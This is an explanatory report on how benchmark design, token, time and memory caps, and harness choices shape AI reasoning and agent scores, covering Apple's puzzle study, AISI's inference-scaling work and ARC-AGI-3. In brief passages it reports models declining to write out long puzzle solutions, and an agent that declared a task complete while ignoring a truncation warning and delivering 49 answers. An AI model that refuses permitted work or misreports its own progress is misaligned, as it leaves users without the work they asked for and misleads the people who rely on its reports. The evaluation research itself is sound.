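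Apple's scoring could not separate refusals from failed attempts. The researchers kept only responses in the requested format, which would have removed a plain refusal but kept a refusal followed by a careless list of moves. The paper reports 25 samples per model and puzzle size, but 25 runs can't produce a score of 18.2%, so the number of responses scored evidently varied. Without the count of discarded responses, readers can't tell how often models declined.

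Models' refusal to write out long solutions does not fully explain their failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model should have had little reason to refuse, but it still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Its working per request also became shorter at that point.

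### River crossings with no solution

The River Crossing test had a worse fault. The puzzle always has a solution if the boat has at least four seats. With k seats and k no more than 3, it has one only if

n ≤ 2k − 1

Apple's researchers used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, which made every puzzle with six or more pairs impossible. They asked how the group should cross, required a list of moves, and scored anything else as zero. Even a model that proved the crossing impossible would have failed, so the false negative rate on these puzzles was 100%.

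A short program could have detected the impossible puzzles. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat is on one bank or the other, which gives 2^13 = 8,192 arrangements, few enough for a computer to search in well under a second. Impossible puzzles can be useful test items, but only if the prompt allows "no solution" as an answer and the grader accepts it.

The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their main finding survives, because the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. An example in their appendix strongly supports them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a puzzle with only two pairs after rejecting several legal moves and failing to notice an illegal one. Neither the token limit nor an impossible puzzle can explain that failure, because the solution takes five moves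 and the prompt included a correct one to illustrate the format.

Not all reasoning models failed, however. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, with prompts close to Apple's, and it had little trouble with two-seat boats. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and four seats. The hardest case was five pairs with three seats, where few sequences of moves work.

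A puzzle's wording may also make a score too high. Chan found that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle under its familiar names, "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". They sometimes gave the right answer even though their working did not lead to it, which suggests they remembered the solution. Apple's less familiar wording may therefore have been the better test of reasoning.

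### Solution length as a measure of difficulty

Apple's researchers were surprised that Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle after four moves. They suggested that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. Chan objects that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia.

Opus and Lawsen's better explanation is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule determines each move in Tower of Hanoi, whereas River Crossing requires searching through many possible boatloads. Chan notes that their table puts Blocks World in the wrong complexity class and doubts their claim that this version of River Crossing is NP-hard, but their argument doesn't depend on either label.

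The 100-pair result supports it. With four seats, two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the group can repeat this until everyone is over. Nobody leaves their own agent, so no move breaks the rules. The crossing takes 197 moves but hardly any planning. Five pairs with three seats need far fewer moves, but that puzzle was much harder for Gemini.

Shojaee and colleagues accept part of this. Their appendix reports that the number of moves predicts accuracy within a puzzle but not between puzzles.

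### Writing a program instead

Opus and Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but gave no accuracy figures and said they had run too few trials for firm statistics. The result is still credible because Chan also notes that leading models can write this program in Python.

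Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reasoning, and they compare letting a model write code to letting a student use integration software in a mathematics exam. They also point out that models have probably seen the standard program in training, which is a fair objection to treating the program as proof of reasoning. But the program does prove that the models knew the procedure, so something else must have caused their failure to list the moves. Chan sees no reason to leave out the code interpreter that ordinary chatbots already have when the aim is to find out what an AI system can do. A puzzle with unfamiliar rules would be a better test of a model with tools, because the model couldn't rely on a program it remembered.

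### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

Apple's researchers also put an algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. For Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the problem was carrying out the steps. The Checker Jumping result is less clear because the algorithm was a trial-and-error search, so a model following it would still have had to explore dead ends. Chan notes that such a search grows exponentially with the number of checkers. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design for both puzzles. It supplies the optimal strategy and has the model write down the position after every move, so the researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the pieces.

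Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested execution more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle, and shuffled the disk labels to keep the models from reciting a memorised solution. The prompt gave a rule for which disk to move, based on the move number in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100, and its lowest 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell sharply as c increased.

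The researchers explain this with small errors in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that selects which earlier text to use. These errors build up until one produces a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can push the output. With two directions it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

If a model with this error pattern solved half of its 7-disk puzzles, it would solve 94% with 6 disks, 16% with 8 and 4% with 9. The sharp drop in Apple's graphs could therefore occur even if the model reasoned the same way at every size. It appears partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

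Raju and Netrapalli found that this curve fits better than the p^L formula for independent mistakes. A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, and the curve didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition until the prompt specified a method. But the mechanism does account for another of Apple's results. When Apple's researchers removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, the model still failed, at 8 disks instead of 9. Removing that randomness would not prevent errors in attention, because they occur before the model picks a word.

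The same reasoning limits what the stepwise experiment proves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues rightly conclude from Gemini's failures at 8 disks that output limits were not the only cause. Their conclusion that the model has "cognition limitations" is less certain. Even when the task is divided into short requests, the model must still make 255 correct moves in total. They ran only 10 trials per size, and even 10 failures out of 10 would be compatible with a true success rate of 26%. The format also adds the task of working out from the disks' positions how far the solution has progressed.

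In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns and shared a record of the moves. They did worse, struggling with 4 or more disks. Most runs broke no rules but moved disks back and forth without making progress, so those failures came from poor planning.

### Results with newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' accuracy was again high on small puzzles and dropped suddenly on larger ones, often by more than 50%.

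Utsho and colleagues' interpretation is less well supported than their result. They assume that a model with genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, and that a sudden drop points to pattern matching. But they also estimate the chance of success as p^L and note that this produces a sharp collapse, so a model that reasons correctly but occasionally slips would show the same drop. They also give no solvability condition for River Crossing, although they give one for the water-jug puzzle.

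The puzzle size at which a model fails can still increase a lot. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, about twice the number of moves needed to solve the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi. This makes a fixed limit of around 100 moves unlikely, though it doesn't show that GPT-5 could solve the 10-disk puzzle, because the steps in the test were simpler than Hanoi moves.

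### Which failures came from the test

The evidence supports different explanations for different parts of the collapse:

| Puzzle | Most likely cause of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 to 8 disks | Models made mistakes while carrying out a procedure they knew |
| Tower of Hanoi, 9 to 12 disks | The same mistakes, models declining to do the work, and too little room for careful working at the upper end |
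| Tower of Hanoi, 13 disks or more | The answer did not fit within the token limit (except for o3-mini at 13 disks) |
| River Crossing, 2 to 5 pairs | Models searched badly or misapplied the rules |
| River Crossing, 6 pairs or more with three seats | The puzzle had no solution |
| Checker Jumping and Blocks World | Probably the models, since the critics identified no specific fault in these tests |

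The design faults exaggerated the collapse but did not cause it. In both disputed puzzles, the models were already failing at sizes where a correct answer existed and would have fitted within the output limit. Those failures show that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long procedures and some short searches. They don't establish a fundamental barrier, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could already solve River Crossing puzzles that the models in Apple's test could not.

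Checker Jumping may be the best remaining evidence for Apple's view. Models failed it with four checkers on each side, which takes only 24 moves to solve, so neither the token limit nor accumulated small errors convincingly explains the failure. Chan did not examine Checker Jumping or Blocks World, and most of the public argument was about Tower of Hanoi.

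## Limits on tokens, turns, time and hardware

A 13-disk Tower of Hanoi solution cannot fit into 64,000 tokens, however good the model is. Most benchmark limits don't make success impossible, but they stop runs that might have succeeded with a higher limit, and the benchmark counts those runs as failures.

Evaluators limit tokens, turns (one turn is a call to the model plus any tools it then uses), time, money, or the test machine's memory and processing power. These limits keep tests affordable and comparable, and they used to do little harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with the security firm Irregular in March 2026. According to that study, older models soon lost track of long tasks, so a bigger budget mostly made their failed attempts longer. AISI found that recent models can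 make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

As is typical, *CheckerBench* (2026), which asks agents to write programs that find bugs in other code, counts runs that hit the limit as unsuccessful and keeps all 300 tasks in the denominator. Leaving those runs out would be worse, because an agent could then raise its score by stalling on hard tasks. But the score doesn't distinguish a run that needed ten more minutes from one that would never have succeeded. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial ends before a patient recovers. They call the observation censored, because they know only that recovery takes longer than the trial did.

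A cap doesn't always lower a score. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark about which proposed changes to a mathematics library get accepted, gave OpenAI's Codex 900 seconds per item and Anthropic's Claude Code 300. No completed Codex run took more than 300 seconds, so the extra time made no practical difference. But in one small program-repair experiment in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), a weak open model fixed 11.1% of the programs without a cap and none under any cap. All 108 capped runs ran out of budget. In the paper's main experiment, which used a stronger model, telling the agent its budget helped no more than adding a placebo sentence to the prompt.

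### Capability curves and the flattening test

A more informative record includes when each run succeeded. Let κ be the number of tokens a run has used when it first submits a correct answer. The capability curve is then

S(t) = (number of runs with κ ≤ t) / (total number of runs)

or the share of runs solved within t tokens. A benchmark score with a cap of T tokens is the single point S(T).

An evaluator can plot success rate against the cap from one set of runs at a high cap, by checking which runs would have succeeded under each lower one. *CheckerBench* does this for limits in minutes, and *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, does it for limits in dollars. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit, which may be wrong if the agent plans around a deadline.

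If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, test for this with the gain from the last doubling of the budget:

g = (S(T) − S(T/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The rate of improvement, g, is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. When the number of tokens doubles, g is the gain in score divided by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.30. A curve counts as flat if g is below 1. Suppose a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61% at 10 million. Then g is about 3.3, so the curve is still rising, and if the trend continued the model would reach about 64% at 100 million.

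Very few runs can decide whether a curve counts as rising. Each Terminal-Bench curve is based on 430 runs, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough. Each FrontierMath curve is based on 60 runs, so one is enough. The test is therefore better at warning that a cap may be too low than at measuring how much the cap lowers the score.

### What larger budgets added on seven benchmarks

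McFadyen and colleagues at AISI used the test in the broadest study of budgets so far. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks, and reused AISI's results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden string by exploiting a deliberately vulnerable system. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

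The team allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run on the main benchmarks, and 50 or 100 million on the cybersecurity ones. These totals include input, so text that the model rereads counts every time. An agent that rereads 65,000 tokens of history on each turn will use up 10 million in about 150 turns. To keep long runs going, the harness used compaction: once the history passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the older part. (Memory handling matters even more in ARC-AGI-3, the subject of the next section.)

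Models could also submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the harness prompted them to refine it or try a different approach. In one condition the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and in the other it was told whether the answer was correct. To prevent endless loops, a second model ended the run if at least the last three submissions were equivalent. Each model made five runs per task in each condition.

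The table compares scores at these caps with scores at the largest budgets that published evaluations typically use. It pools both conditions and averages the gain across models.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
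| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure of 11.7 points comes from only 12 problems, so it represents fewer than two problems. The two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while the newer ones generally kept improving, so a low cap would have made the generations look closer together than they were.

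HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, is the clearest case where the token budget was already large enough. All six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The models had no tools, and AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

The flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro is harder to interpret because faulty tasks may account for part of the plateau. The models averaged 67% at the cap on the original version of the benchmark, and OpenAI's reviewers later judged about three in ten of its tasks to be broken. More tokens don't help an agent guess a requirement that appears only in the hidden tests.

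The stopping rule could also flatten the curves. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept repeating its answer. On Terminal-Bench, 34.5% of runs ran out of tokens. A higher token cap would barely help a model that has stopped trying new approaches, but a different harness might get it to try more of them.

### Two figures for software tasks

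*More compute, more capability*, AISI's blog post about the same research, gives a much larger figure for software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table start from much larger budgets.

Neither Terminal-Bench nor SWE-Bench Pro has an official token limit, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens models use before they reach the usual limits on time or turns. Terminal-Bench allows 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, depending on the task, or an estimated 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations allow 50 to 250 turns, or an estimated 473,000 to 16 million tokens. The table uses the top of each range, while the blog post starts near the bottom.

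For Terminal-Bench, the lower starting point is probably closer to ordinary practice. The median time limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks allow far fewer than 7.3 million tokens. Going beyond the benchmark's most generous limit adds only 1.3 points, but its usual limits could still be too low.

Readers often can't tell where a published score lies on the curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit.

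### Why longer tasks run out first

AISI compared how long tasks take skilled people with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve them. It used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks. Tokens rose with human time along a power law:

tokens needed ≈ A × (human time)^β

where AISI puts β between about 0.7 and 1.0. If β is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget then leaves short tasks untouched and cuts off every task above a certain length. AISI's own round numbers, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, imply even faster growth than its exponent does. In either case, the tasks that the cap removes are the ones that would show how far the model can go.

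The time horizon therefore depends on the token budget. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier model's 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, and another recent model's from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. If tokens were the only obstacle and β were 1, a budget 20 times larger would have produced a horizon 20 times longer. The actual increases were about sevenfold and sixfold, so the models must also have failed for other reasons.

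A larger token budget also raises the estimated speed of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, from runs with the smaller budget, that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. If it grew 60% faster, it would double about every 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because the earlier estimate covers a longer period than the 60% figure does.

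Other cybersecurity results also show gains from larger token budgets. AISI and Irregular found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens on The Last Ones and a second simulated attack, with no plateau. Newer models also did better with the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate exact success rates, and that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

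In these tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this smooth rise in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* by looking at individual tasks. A model uses a similar number of tokens each time it succeeds at a given task, so its chance of success stays low until the budget reaches that number and then climbs quickly. The overall curve is smooth because each increase in the budget gives the model enough tokens for a few more tasks.

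Retries may not make up for a low token limit. Suppose a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens per attempt. Instead of one 50-million-token run per task, it could make 25 of these shorter attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success on every task, the model would solve about 72% of them. But if most of the unsolved tasks need 20 million tokens, all 25 attempts will usually fail.

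MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off as the token budget grows for models from every release period it examines, but that newer models level off at larger budgets. A token cap that was high enough for one generation can therefore be too low for the next.

### Time limits

In tests, coding agents may run out of time before they run out of tokens. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and reran 19 agents on the repaired version. Even then, more than half of the failed runs were timeouts, and for some harnesses the share was about 68%.

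Some of these agents were slow rather than incapable. At the default limits, GPT-5.4's score differed by 20 points between harnesses, but the gap closed with more time. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, more time shrank the gap from 30 points to 5. In an earlier version of the study, Buchanan, Linderman and Re called the difference between OpenAI's Codex harness and the Terminus-2 harness "wall-clock-bound rather than capability-bound". The remaining 5-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini suggests that this is mostly but not entirely true.

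*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) found that its standard Terminal-Bench agent waited for a fixed period after typing each command, even if the command had already finished. These waits used up a quarter to a third of the time budget, and about a fifth of the runs timed out. The paper's improved harness checks the terminal and continues as soon as the command is done. Time limits also penalise a model for slow servers. Anthropic has noticed its pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but it hasn't measured the effect.

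### Memory limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect of memory and processor limits by running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six configurations. The strictest gave each task the resources that the benchmark recommends and shut down the agent's environment as soon as it exceeded them. The most generous had no cap.

| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strictest setting |
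| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by more than the drop in crashes could explain, because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the environment runs out of memory before they write any code. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

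So the strict setting partly tests whether an agent uses resources sparingly. That can be worth testing, but a leaderboard doesn't show which setting produced a score. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

The Terminal-Bench team has since loosened the benchmark's limits. In May 2026, it reported that eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team used Anthropic's method to find settings that don't affect the results, and gave every task eight hours. Frontier models now rarely or never time out, but some runs still fail because the model exceeds a separate limit on output tokens.

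### Caps that block every answer

A cap on output can reduce a capable model's score almost to zero. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One of them, SecEval, allows five output tokens per question, which is enough for a model that replies with just a letter. But the Azure service they used to run GPT-5.4 rejects any output limit below 16 tokens, so every request failed. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters, and accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

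The score should have looked suspicious, because random guessing would score much higher. About 58% of SecEval's questions have one correct answer among four options, so guessing on those questions alone would earn about 14% on the whole benchmark.

A similar failure on another benchmark, RedSage-Bench, came from a stop sequence, a string of characters that ends the output. The official setup stopped at the first line break. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 starts with reasoning that contains line breaks, so the harness cut it off before it answered. Removing the stop sequence, allowing enough tokens for the reasoning and ignoring that reasoning when extracting the answer raised the score by 85.9 points. Each of these two faults affected only one of the ten models tested, so plausible scores from the other models did not show that the setup worked for every model.

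Output limits especially affect reasoning models, because their reasoning often counts towards the limit. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested 11 models on one prompt with limits of 1,500 and 8,000 output tokens. Eight failed with the lower limit but gave valid output with the higher one. Sarkar had earlier reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible, but withdrew the claim after noticing that the test software recorded any reply slower than 60 seconds as a connection failure. The timeout is the most likely explanation, but Sarkar can't confirm it because the provider has retired the models.

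### Feedback and the best of many answers

Larger budgets can also make a model look more useful than it is. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as solved if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model can't identify which one. Repeated submissions raised scores by amounts ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the latter, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 without it.

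This makes the 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam hard to translate into real use. The models had no tools on that benchmark and could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so a budget of millions mostly went to producing more answers. A dozen different answers to a hard chemistry question may be no more useful to someone than one. When the team scored each run by its first or last submission instead, most solve rates fell. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, they tended to keep a correct answer once they had it.

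Taking the best of several marks also favours marks that are too high by chance. HealthBench's grader is a small language model whose marks differed from the consensus of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because they go both ways, which is true of an average but not of a maximum. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the best mark among three equally good answers would be about 0.20 too high. The risk is small on Humanity's Last Exam, because in a check the same grader marked only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers as correct. It also rejected 12% of the correct answers, so those scores are more likely to be too low.

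Feedback explains little of the gain on FrontierMath, where going beyond the typical budget added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without it. Feedback is also realistic in some kinds of work. A programmer can run tests, a proof checker can verify a proof, and an attacker can see whether an attack worked. The objection is therefore weakest for the cybersecurity results and strongest for open questions that nobody can easily check.

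### Cost as part of the measurement

A model that needs 50 million tokens for a job may be too expensive to use, and if so, a low score under a modest token cap correctly reflects how practical it is. A July 2026 note by METR treats ability as a curve of score against spending, which evaluators can compare with what people would achieve for the same money.

Runs with high token limits still cost little for many tasks. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Even $60 is probably much less than a skilled person would be paid for a 14-hour task.

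Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. At the lower cap, each success takes about 40 million tokens, because nearly every run fails and uses its full budget. At the higher cap, each success takes between 117 million and 167 million, depending on how early the successful runs finish, but the model solves six times as many tasks. The choice of cap depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what the model can do economically or what it can do at all. The second question matters more for the safety thresholds discussed later.

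Using a budget well is also a skill. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into efficient tools for large workloads within a limit of 5 million tokens. Without the limit, some agents improved substantially, but most still fell short for reasons other than the budget. In 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent chose to stop and declared the task complete. One of these agents stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. It had read a shortened view of its input file, ignored the warning that the text was incomplete, and delivered 49 answers for a file that held millions of items.

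A bigger budget does not always produce a measurable gain. In *Beyond Success Rate*, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by 0.9 points (95% interval −4.9 to +6.9). That interval includes both no effect and a gain large enough to change a ranking.

Evaluators also need many tokens to test models with large budgets. Five runs on each of 107 tasks, at up to 50 million tokens a run, can take almost 27 billion. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. But the newer models solved some tasks that earlier results gave little reason to expect they would solve, so short runs can show which model is better without showing what that model could do with a larger budget.

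## Memory, tools and efficiency scoring in ARC-AGI-3

A large token budget doesn't help an agent much if it keeps losing track of what it has learned. The clearest published example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another. The benchmark's scoring rule is also unusually strict, so an agent can finish most of a game and still get a low score.

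### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it has to send to the companies' servers, and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition.

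On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses a key, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects, so general knowledge helps little. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize paid members of the public to try the games at a test centre in San Francisco. It kept a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished every level on their first attempt. This is why it says humans can solve 100% of the games, but most individual attempts failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts on the public games, of which players finished 145, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only two of the 14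 who tried the hardest did.

The leading models did far worse. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best semi-private score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

### The scoring rule

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares an agent's actions on each level with a human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the agent needs a, the level earns

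(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. An unfinished level earns nothing. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning before a move is free. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, and it can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose an agent finishes the first four of five levels and uses twice as many actions as the baseline on each. Its score depends heavily on which parts of the rule one applies:

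| Scoring method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Share of levels finished | 80% |
| Share finished, with more weight on later levels | 66.7% |
| The same weights, with half credit for twice the actions | 33.3% |
| The official rule, with quarter credit for twice the actions | 16.7% |

The official figure is 0.25 × 10/15, because the four finished levels have 10 of the 15 units of weight.

ARC Prize wanted to measure how quickly an agent learns, but a program can sometimes finish a level without understanding it by trying enough moves. In a 2025 preview competition, the top two entries both tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, and the first-place entry scored 12.58%. Counting actions penalises this kind of search and allows a direct comparison with people. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that without the squaring, an agent that used twice as many actions as a person would get half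 credit, which would make it harder to distinguish near-human play from much worse play.

These choices make sense for a test of learning speed, but they make the score a poor estimate of how many levels an agent can finish.

### What a score below 1% could mean

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn less than 4%. But the cutoff also prevents the agent from attempting later levels, since it has to finish each level to reach the next. An agent that needs six times the human baseline to finish the first of five levels, then matches the baseline on the other four, would score 94% without the cutoff and 0% with it.

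The cutoff also limits how much of the launch result the scoring rule could explain. Every level finished in time earns at least 4%, so a model that scored 0.5% overall must have failed, for whatever reason, to finish at least seven-eighths of the levels in time, counted by weight.

Claude Opus 4.7's attempt at the public game ka59 shows how little the efficiency term mattered at this stage. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the model finished only the first of seven levels, in 37 actions, and scored 2.04% for the game. Matching the human baseline on that level would have raised the score to only 3.6%.

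### Whose moves set the baseline

At launch, the second-best human player on each level set the baseline, and an agent could score at most 100% on a level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted at the time that an agent got no bonus for beating the human baseline.

ARC Prize later found two problems with this. In at least one level, players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest route, so luck on that one choice could dominate a score. And someone who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still couldn't score 100%. In April 2026 ARC Prize therefore moved the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on each level to 115%. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. A more generous baseline mostly rescales scores on levels that a model has already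 finished, so it does little for a model that finishes hardly any.

The median player is still fairly good, because the median covers only people who finished the level. In the public game sp80, two of 12 people reached the end, and the slower one sets the baseline for the last level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

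ARC Prize's two descriptions of the cap also differ. The documentation caps the level score at 1.15, while the equation in the paper caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of 1.32. An agent that gets the maximum on the first four of five levels could use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% under the documentation, or 68% more under the equation. The difference matters only near the top of the scale, where the newest models now are.

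### What the official harness discarded

The official harness gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, should try to win, and would have its whole reply carried over to the next turn. But reasoning models do much of their thinking in private before they reply. OpenAI examined its model GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

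The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 grids. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions. By the end of that level, a model would have lost the start of it and everything from earlier levels.

ARC Prize at first attributed the low scores to the models. It reviewed 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games, and described three common failures. The models noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and finished levels without learning from them. A harness that keeps deleting a model's reasoning would be expected to cause the last failure, but it can't explain all the failures. In one game, Opus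 had discovered by its sixth step that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two.

Around the release of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, ARC Prize also reworded the official prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Even official scores from before and after that change therefore come from slightly different tests.

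### OpenAI's test in July 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the official harness. OpenAI found this puzzling because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. The company reran the 25 public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, called retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking in the conversation from one action to the next, and compaction summarises old history instead of dropping it.

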